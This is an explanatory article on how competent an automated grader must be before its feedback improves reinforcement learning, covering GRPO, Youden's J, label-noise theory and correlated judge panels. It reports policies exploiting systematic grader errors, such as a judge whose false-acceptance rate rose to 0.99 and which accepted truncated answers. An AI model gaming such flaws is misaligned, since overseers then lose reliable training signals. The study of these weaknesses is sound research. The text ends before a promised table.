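# How competent an automated overseer must be before its feedback helps training

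## What an automated overseer does in training and how its errors are measured

An automated overseer is a program or AI model that grades another model's answers, and those grades are used to train the other model. Developers use overseers because a training run produces far more answers than people could grade. Some overseers are short programs that compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. Others are language models, either prompted to judge whether an answer is right or trained to give it a score. All of them make mistakes, and the model being trained (called the policy in reinforcement learning) learns from the mistakes as well as the correct grades. The practical question is how many mistakes, and of what kind, an overseer can make before its feedback does the policy more harm than good.

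*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a small experiment in which one model, the judge, supplied the reward for training another, the policy. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and initially solved 61% of 200 held-out school arithmetic problems. The judge had 0.6 billion parameters. It read each problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, and the reward was how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. After 150 training steps, the policy solved 46.5% of the problems, and its best score during training was only 0.3 points above its starting score. When the reward came from gold labels (the true verdicts, which a developer normally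 lacks), the same training recipe raised the policy's score to about 65%.

The judge here was smaller than the policy but about as skilled, since it could solve 58.5% of the problems itself. The run is therefore poor evidence about graders much weaker than the model they grade, but it does show that a judge can beat chance and still make the model it trains worse. *ExpRL* (2026) also used a judge smaller than the policy, training an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and found judging on mathematics far more reliable when the judge had a correct reference answer.

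### Three routes from verdict to training

An overseer's verdicts can reach the policy as text to imitate, as preferences or as rewards. Its mistakes do different damage on each route.

In imitation, the overseer determines what the policy learns to reproduce. A weaker model may write the labels, or a checker may filter the policy's own answers so that the policy trains only on those it accepts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, describes the common training methods with a single formula that gives each answer a weight. Filtering gives every accepted answer the same positive weight and every rejected answer a weight of zero. A wrong answer that the checker accepts therefore counts as much as a right one, while rejecting a right answer only makes the training set smaller.

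Preference feedback asks less of the overseer, which only has to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Many such choices train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score, and the policy then trains to raise that score. Mistakes can enter twice, once in the choices and once when the reward model extends them to answers nobody compared. (A shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs.)

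When the overseer supplies rewards, it scores new answers during training, and each batch of scores changes the policy that writes the next batch. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the score comes from a check such as an answer key or a test suite. The changing policy distinguishes this route from the others. *DeepSeekMath* compared imitating answers sampled once, at the start, with imitating answers sampled continually from the current policy. The two did about equally well early on, but continual sampling did clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. As the policy changes, though, its answers also become less like those on which the overseer was measured. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice for the current policy, and retrains it on new samples during training.

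### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments on faulty rewards use GRPO or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step into four operations. The policy samples a group of answers to one question. The overseer scores each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer an advantage:

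$$A_i = \frac{s_i - m}{d}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $m$ is the group's mean score and $d$ is its standard deviation. The parameters are then updated to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping often limits how far one step can move the probability of any word, and a penalty often discourages drift away from a reference model, usually the one training began with. Wang's runs did not use this penalty.

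Suppose the group has four answers, one correct and three wrong, and the overseer gives 1 to answers it judges right and 0 to answers it judges wrong. The advantages then depend on the overseer's mistakes as follows.

| What the overseer does | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Also accepts A | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
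| Accepts A, rejects the correct answer | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One false acceptance weakens the push towards the correct answer and pushes the model equally towards a wrong one. If the overseer also rejects the correct answer, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer and away from the correct one. An overseer that accepts all four answers has no effect in this step, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and so responds only to differences within the group.

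*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, lists two variants of this calculation that recur in the literature. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer received the same reward. Neither variant can detect whether an answer deserved its reward.

### Measuring an overseer's mistakes

Two rates describe an overseer that accepts or rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's J:

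$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect overseer has J = 1. One that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. Rad and colleagues derive that when mistakes are random, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is proportional to J, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

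Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is more familiar than J but much less useful, because it depends on how many of the answers are correct. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a real example in which judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 0.90, caught 57% of the violations and had a J of 0.49. Another had a lower accuracy, 0.85, but caught 76% of the violations and had a J of 0.61. A judge that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 0.92, higher than both. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of negatives correctly rejected. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order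 as J. The paper is about comparing finished models, but its argument also applies to training, because the mix of correct and wrong answers shifts throughout training.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it too depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Suppose the policy gets 5% of answers right on a hard task, and the overseer has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Out of 1,000 answers, the overseer accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 19% of the rewarded answers are correct, even though J is 0.7. That precision is worryingly low for a data set meant for imitation, but it is more encouraging for reinforcement learning because it is nearly four times the policy's 5% success rate. Precision exceeds the policy's success rate whenever J is above zero.

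Real overseers differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another study tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on artificially corrupted answers and found that it accepted 2.0% of the wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The last three columns below are calculated from these rates.

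| Overseer | TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy when 90% of answers are correct | Accuracy when 5% are correct | Precision when 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Rule-based checker | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Language-model verifier | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 82% | 67% | 12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 65% | 96% | 62% |
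| Wang's 0.6-billion-parameter judge | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 77% | 47% | 7% |

When most of the answers are correct, the useless overseer in the top row is more accurate than three of the four real ones. AceMath-7B-RM looks mediocre or excellent depending entirely on which policy it grades.

When an overseer gives graded scores, its TPR and FPR depend on the threshold used to turn scores into verdicts. Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, which gave the FPR of 0.55 in the table. Such overseers also need a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as AUC, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and Wang's judge started at 0.702.

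A high AUC does not guarantee that an overseer is useful for GRPO, because researchers usually compute AUC over answers to many questions at once, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. An overseer that only recognized easy questions, and scored every answer to them highly, could have a high AUC while giving the policy nothing to learn from. A related problem may explain why, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter one, and why the judges' usefulness as a reward did not exactly follow their accuracy on a fixed test. Some of the larger judges bunched their scores at the extremes, which left smaller differences within each group for the policy to learn from.

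### Random and systematic errors

None of these measures shows which wrong answers the overseer accepts. In the earlier example, the policy is right 5% of the time, and the overseer has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. If GRPO samples answers in groups of four and all questions are equally hard, all four answers are wrong in 81% of groups. In 59% of those groups, the overseer accepts some of the answers but not all, so GRPO updates the policy anyway. In nearly half of all groups, then, the update comes only from the overseer's mistakes.

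The effect of an overseer's mistakes on training depends on which wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts them at random, the resulting updates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel over many groups. If it tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, the updates add up, and the policy learns to sound confident.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, and as systematic if its chance also depends on features of the question or the answer, such as a keyword, a format, or a number close to the right one. If errors are random, the TPR and FPR stay constant throughout training, because the policy can't change them. If errors are systematic, these rates can change, because the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a false acceptance and avoid whatever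 triggers a false rejection. A J measured before training then describes only the answers the policy gave before training.

This happened to Wang's judge. Its FPR rose from 0.55 before training to 0.99 in steps 101 to 150, so its J at the same threshold was at most 0.01. The wrong answers it accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions that reached the wrong number, not answers that relied on a special word to fool the judge. However, Wang also found that the judge accepted 97% of wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit.

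Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error "exploitable" only if it is a false acceptance whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if only answers in an unfamiliar programming language would trigger a verifier's flaw, the flaw may remain indefinitely without consequence.

### Harmful compared with what

A competence threshold is how good an overseer must be before training on its feedback stops doing worse than some baseline. Studies use at least four baselines, and the same overseer can meet the threshold for one but not another.

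The untrained model is the obvious baseline and the easiest to beat. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Training with gold labels raised that score by 29.1 points, and training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised it by 21.4. An overseer with J = 0 therefore beat the untrained model, so a gain over that baseline may have nothing to do with the overseer's judgment. Random rewards mostly failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify habits the model already has even when the reward carries no information, though other researchers dispute that explanation.

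A stricter baseline is training that rewards format alone, for instance by rewarding any answer that contains the box in which the checker expects the result. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, this added 13.8 points. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much format contributed to reported gains. The study compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with their untrained versions, using multiple-choice tests from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with answer-reading programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points on the same outputs with a program that also recognized answers stated in plain text. In the pooled results, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. That share was close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, so researchers have to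 run the format baseline for each model.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives the clearest case in which the choice of baseline decides whether an overseer counts as competent enough. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against an answer key from which they had removed every correct entry they could find. An overseer using that key rejects correct answers and accepts certain wrong ones, so its J is below zero. With one try per problem, the resulting model still beat the untrained one. However, it only matched format-only training on some tests and trailed it by up to 5.6 points on others, and it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct labels. The answer key therefore clears the competence threshold when the baseline is the untrained model but falls far short when the baseline is training on correct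 labels. With several tries per problem, the untrained model did better than the trained one, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems the policy could solve.

Gold labels are the highest standard for an overseer's feedback, and training on them also tests whether a recipe can teach the policy anything. In Wang's experiments, gold rewards raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points but gave a 0.5-billion-parameter policy no detectable gain. The smaller policy also stayed flat under a 7-billion-parameter judge, but the judge's errors were not necessarily the cause.

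The remaining baseline is an earlier checkpoint from the same run. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, Wang's larger policy was 3.7 points above its starting accuracy at step 40 but had dropped from 61% to 43% by step 150. The judge therefore appears helpful if a researcher reports the best checkpoint and very harmful if they report the last. The early gain is also uncertain, because it is about one standard error and the highest of some twenty measurements. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report both checkpoints, which is sensible for published comparisons. But a developer who has only the judge's scores can't identify the best checkpoint, because that requires gold labels, and the judge's acceptance rate kept rising as the policy got worse.

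## Theory: learning from wrong labels

The theory of imperfect labels dates from the 1980s. It applies most directly to imitation, where the learner copies labels that exist before training starts. With enough data, a learner can become far more accurate than its labeller if the labeller's errors are random, but if the errors concentrate on recognizable cases, the learner copies them too. More data then only makes it reproduce those errors more closely.

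### The price of random errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a customs official learning to recognize smugglers by sight. During training, a search of each traveller's luggage supplies a label, which is wrong with probability η regardless of the traveller. The official has a list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

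A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. The sum is

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. As long as η is below 1/2, every other rule disagrees more often. Random errors therefore don't change the ranking of the rules, but they shrink the gaps between their disagreement rates. With perfect labels, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees 10 percentage points more often than the correct rule. At η = 0.4 the gap is 2 points, and at η = 0.45 it is 1 point.

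The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the resulting bound in this form:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With m examples, the official has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule that misjudges less than a fraction ε of travellers. The last column of the table below shows the formula's result for 1,000 candidate rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

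| Share of wrong labels (η) | 1 − 2η | Data needed, relative to η = 0 | Examples under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 53,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 212,000 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 5.3 million |

The absolute counts are pessimistic (Laird derived a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε²), so the multipliers are more useful. The factor 1 − 2η is Youden's J for an overseer whose two error rates both equal η. Wrong labels therefore multiply the data needed by about 1/J², which is modest for a decent overseer but very large for one that barely beats chance.

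When the error rate η is 1/2, no number of labels is enough to learn the correct rule, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Above 1/2, the labels are informative again, but they indicate the opposite of the correct rule.

### More than two possible labels

An error rate of one half is the boundary only when there are two possible labels. With K labels, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common for each example until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, certain neural networks can learn the best possible classifier at any error rate below that boundary, without special treatment of the wrong labels.

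An earlier experiment had already come close to the boundary. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. This is plausible because the correct digit is still the most common label, by a narrow margin, although 89% of the labels are wrong. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of 101 labels about 11 are right on average, and each of the nine wrong digits appears about 10 times. Here too, the training set had to be larger as the share of correct labels fell.

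We can't infer that a labeller of mathematics or law can be wrong 89% of the time and still be useful for training. Rolnick and colleagues did find robustness when wrong labels leaned towards easily confused classes, but any method of copying labels fails if one particular wrong label becomes more common than the right one. If all the errors on a question fall on the same wrong answer, the labeller has to be right more than half the time. Language models' errors tend to cluster like this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

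### Unequal error rates and the corrected loss

An overseer labels correct answers wrong at rate ρ₊ (1 − TPR) and wrong answers correct at rate ρ₋ (the FPR), and the two rates usually differ. The usual condition for learning is ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, or equivalently J > 0. Under this condition, one of the two rates can exceed 1/2, as Diochnos points out.

However, a learner that simply copies the labels can fail under this condition. Wang's 0.6-billion-parameter judge, for example, accepted 80% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. If its errors were random, its most common verdict would be "correct" for both kinds of answer. A model that learned to predict the most likely verdict would then accept everything, even with unlimited verdicts to train on, and its J would be zero.

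The verdicts still carry information, since correct answers receive the verdict "correct" more often than wrong ones do. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, gives two ways to recover it. The simpler one is to move the threshold so that the learner accepts an answer only if the chance of a "correct" verdict exceeds (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. For Wang's judge that is 67.5%, halfway between 55% and 80%.

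The other method changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Let ℓ(t, y) be the penalty for predicting t when the label is y, where y is +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong". The corrected loss is

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+}-\rho_{-}}$$

Its average over the labeller's random errors equals the ordinary loss on the true label. For example, let the ordinary penalty be 1 for a mistaken prediction and 0 for a right one. With the error rates of Wang's judge, the penalties become:

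| Verdict in the training data | Penalty for predicting "correct" | Penalty for predicting "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| "Wrong" | 3.2 | −2.2 |

A truly correct answer gets the first verdict 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The average loss is then 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0 for predicting "correct" and 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × (−2.2) = 1 for predicting "wrong", the same as with perfect labels.

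The correction divides by J, so it amplifies noise as J shrinks and is undefined at J = 0. Here the penalties range from −2.2 to 3.2 instead of 0 to 1, so a learner needs many more examples before the noise averages out. In Natarajan and colleagues' error bound, the term for the learner's flexibility is proportional to 1/J. An analogous correction exists for rewards.

In a synthetic test, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the methods depend on the error rates, which a developer rarely knows. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck for the whole family of methods and proposes a loss that doesn't use the rates. Natarajan and colleagues themselves tuned the rates by cross-validation, choosing the values that worked best on held-out data. Angluin and Laird had shown that a single error rate, η, can be estimated from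 the noisy labels alone, because the rate at which the best rule disagrees with the labels approaches η as the data grow. This works only if the correct rule is among the candidates and the errors are random. If a wrong rule fits the labels better, a developer could mistake its disagreement rate for a low η.

### When the errors depend on the example

An average error rate below one half does not guarantee that a learner will find the correct rule if the rate varies between examples. Angluin and Laird gave a counterexample with two kinds of case, both of which should be labeled "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of cases, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90%, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, while a rule that labels the first kind "no" and the second "yes" disagrees with only 47.2%.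 The learner becomes more likely to choose the wrong rule as it gets more data.

The same arithmetic applies to overseers that look excellent. Suppose one overseer is always right on 90% of questions but wrong 60% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are of a recognizable kind, such as questions about probability. This overseer is 94% accurate. A learner that copies the overseer's most common verdict for each kind of question will be right on the 90% and wrong on all of the remaining tenth, so it will be only 90% accurate, worse than its labeller. Suppose a second overseer is only 60% accurate, but its errors fall evenly and at random on all questions. Given enough data, its learner approaches 100% accuracy. A developer could not detect the first overseer's problem from J, because J, like accuracy, is an average.

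Under Massart noise, labels are better than chance on every kind of example. The error rate may vary from example to example, but it never exceeds a bound η below 1/2. Equivalently, a biased coin is flipped for each example, and if it lands heads, which happens with probability η, an adversary chooses the label and may leave it correct. A theorem by Robert Sloan, which Diochnos presents, shows that the number of examples that suffices for random flips at rate η also suffices against this adversary. Compared with random flips, the adversary can only correct some of the wrong labels. Each correction removes one disagreement between the labels and the correct rule, and at most one between the labels and any rival rule, so the correct rule's lead can't shrink.

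Finding the best rule in reasonable time is a separate problem. Much of the work concerns halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Efficient algorithms for learning halfspaces when errors are random and uniform have existed since the 1990s. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm with a meaningful guarantee under Massart noise. The algorithm's error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most slightly above η. The paper also proved that minimizing a single convex loss, the standard approach, can fail to do appreciably better than guessing under Massart noise. The standard approach works for uniform errors because the average effect of the noise on each label is known in advance, which isn't the case under Massart noise.

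The guarantee is weak because η is the worst error rate on any example, not the average. If labels are perfect on 99% of examples and wrong 40% of the time on the rest, they are 99.6% accurate, but the guarantee only limits the error to about 40%. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as almost all known learning methods do, can improve on this in general. Ma, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied a target that changes over time, and the error of their efficient learner also starts from η.

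These worst-case results hold for some contrived distribution of examples, so a neural network won't necessarily do this badly on ordinary data. But they mean that a better-than-chance labeller and a feasible amount of computing don't guarantee a good learner.

An adversary who can choose which labels to corrupt is even more dangerous, because they can concentrate the errors where they do the most harm. Suppose a learner chooses the best-fitting rule from a flexible class. To make it wrong on 10% of cases, the adversary can pick a region containing 10% of the data and flip slightly more than half of the labels there, which is just over 5% of all labels. Diochnos works through a case in which more data does not help.

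Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, settled how well any learner can do against such an adversary. If the adversary controls a share η of the labels, a learner that must give a fixed answer to each question can't be guaranteed an error below 2η, however many examples it has. This is because two possible rules may differ on a share 2η of cases, and the adversary can make the labels on those cases an even mix, so that the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that answers those cases at random is wrong on about half of them under either rule, and Blanc constructed learners whose error approaches η by randomizing in this way. With 5% of the labels corrupted, the guaranteed error is then also about 5%, so even these learners are no longer guaranteed to be more accurate than their labels.

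An overseer that writes labels in advance can produce the same data as an adversary if it has a consistent misconception, because the wrong label can then be in the majority throughout some region. This can happen even though nothing makes the overseer's errors fall in the worst places.

### Combining several weak labellers

One apparent remedy is to ask several overseers and take a majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, describes when this works. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

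$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Three judges who are each 0.6 accurate have a joint accuracy of 0.648, and nine have 0.733. As the number of judges grows, their joint accuracy approaches 1. The effect reverses when individual accuracy is below one half, so three judges who are each 0.4 accurate have a joint accuracy of only 0.352.

A majority vote counts all judges equally. The Dawid–Skene estimator, published in 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without gold labels. It typically starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and computes each judge's error rates against it. It then re-estimates the probability of each label, giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This is useful when a few judges are careful and others are careless. But the method assumes that judges err independently given the true label, so if most of them make the same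 mistake, their agreement raises their estimated reliability.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far language models' errors are from being independent. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded), judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the items. The actual majority vote was right on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%.

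Kohli converted the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different mistakes. Using models from different developers barely helped, since their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Unanimity was not a safe filter either, because the judges were wrong 9% of the time when all nine agreed.

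More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes helped little. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on this task, below the plain majority vote. In its best case, on another data set, it closed about a tenth of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires gold labels, gave 72.2%.

Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, which might make the judges look more alike than they are. But Kohli found the same pattern on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with definite answers, where the panel scored 92.7% and its best member scored 95.5%. In the Colombian law benchmark, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Comparing a vote with the best judge is somewhat unfair to voting, because a developer needs gold labels to know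 which judge is best.

Combining judgments can still improve accuracy slightly when their errors are only partly independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model to classify speakers in city council recordings, presented the recordings to it in three ways, and combined the answers by vote. Each method made some errors that neither of the others made. The vote was 87.7% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best method alone, but required three times as many queries.

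### Wrong choices in preference pairs

Preference training needs a model of how often a judge picks the better answer. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some wrong choices. The choice is close to a coin flip when two answers are nearly equal, but the worse answer is unlikely to be chosen when the difference is large. The error rate varies by pair but is always below one half, and the errors fall mostly on pairs where they matter least, so this kind of noise is relatively benign. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 choices from the model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless choice, and still found the scaling trend that its theory predicts,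 with a slightly looser fit. The theory predicts that noisy choices follow the same trend, but only once there are more comparisons.

Suppose the judge also flips each choice at random with probability ε, regardless of how far apart the answers are. The better answer then wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)P, the same formula as for yes-or-no labels. It is still more likely to win if ε is below 1/2, so the flips don't change how the answers rank. But a reward model fitted to these choices will underestimate large differences in quality. At ε = 0.2, for example, an answer that should always win does so only 80% of the time.

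*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for such flips in direct preference optimization and in reward-model training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer recorded as better and $y_l$ the one recorded as worse. This is Natarajan and colleagues' formula with equal error rates. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, a range in which the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule implies at most 2.8 times as much data.

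The correction may matter less than it seems. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated answers whose features followed a normal distribution, with labels flipped independently of those features. Ordinary training recovered the right relative weights for the features on average, so robust methods could improve only the overall scale and calibration of the scores. In GRPO, an error of scale alone is harmless because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

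Flips that depend on the features, however, can bias the reward model. If a judge tends to pick the longer of two answers when they are close in quality, the fitted reward model will assign higher rewards to longer answers of the same quality, and more comparisons from the same judge will only make the estimate of this length effect more precise.

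## Theory: reinforcement learning from a verifier that errs

In reinforcement learning, the graded answers change with the policy, unlike the labels used for imitation, so the theory has to describe how the policy changes during training. Rad and colleagues do this for a deliberately simple case, with one question, answers that are either correct or wrong, a policy trained with GRPO, and a verifier that makes random errors. Their model tracks only p, the probability that the policy's next answer is wrong.

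### The boundary at J = 0

The verifier accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so the average reward is

$$q = \text{TPR}(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, which makes the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ. Correct answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so their average advantages are

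$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the two is J/σ.

To see what this gap does to the policy, suppose that one parameter, z, controls the probability of a wrong answer through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a wrong answer at rate 1 − p and lowers that of a correct answer at rate p. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages. Since wrong answers turn up with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, the average push on z is

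$$p(1-p)A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{correct}} = -p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The probability p in turn responds to z at rate p(1 − p). With learning rate η, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the policy is wrong half the time, then J = 0.6, q = 0.6 and σ is about 0.49, so the advantage gap is about 1.22. A perfect verifier would have σ = 0.5 and a gap of 2, so at this point the policy learns from the flawed verifier at 61% of the speed it would with a perfect one.

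Every factor in the equation except J and the leading minus sign is positive, so p falls towards 0 when J is positive and rises towards 1 when J is negative. In the second case, the policy unlearns what it could do. When J is zero, the policy doesn't change on average, although individual updates still move it at random, by less when groups are larger. Even a verifier that accepts 51% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is therefore good enough for the policy to learn.

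The result about the sign holds more generally than the rest of the equation. In a group of any size, an answer's advantage is never lower when the verifier accepts it. So if the verifier's errors are independent, correct answers have a higher expected advantage than wrong ones whenever the verifier is more likely to accept them.

### Does noise change only the rate?

Rad and colleagues describe the case of J > 0 as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but doesn't change the policy it eventually reaches. They estimate that training with a verifier at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. If slower training were the only effect, a developer could compensate for a poor verifier by training longer.

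The factor of two leaves σ out of the comparison. It is exact for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For GRPO, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the full factor, which is J times the ratio of σ without noise to σ with noise. That ratio changes as the policy improves, and Rad and colleagues' own formulas for late training show the effect. When p is small,

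$$p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2} \ \text{ with no false rejections}, \qquad p \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t} \ \text{ with some}$$

where $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}$. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes ten times as long under the first formula and a hundred times as long under the second.

Integrating Rad and colleagues' equation gives the training times in the table below, as multiples of the time training would take with a perfect verifier. All three verifiers have J = 0.5, and the policy starts out wrong half the time.

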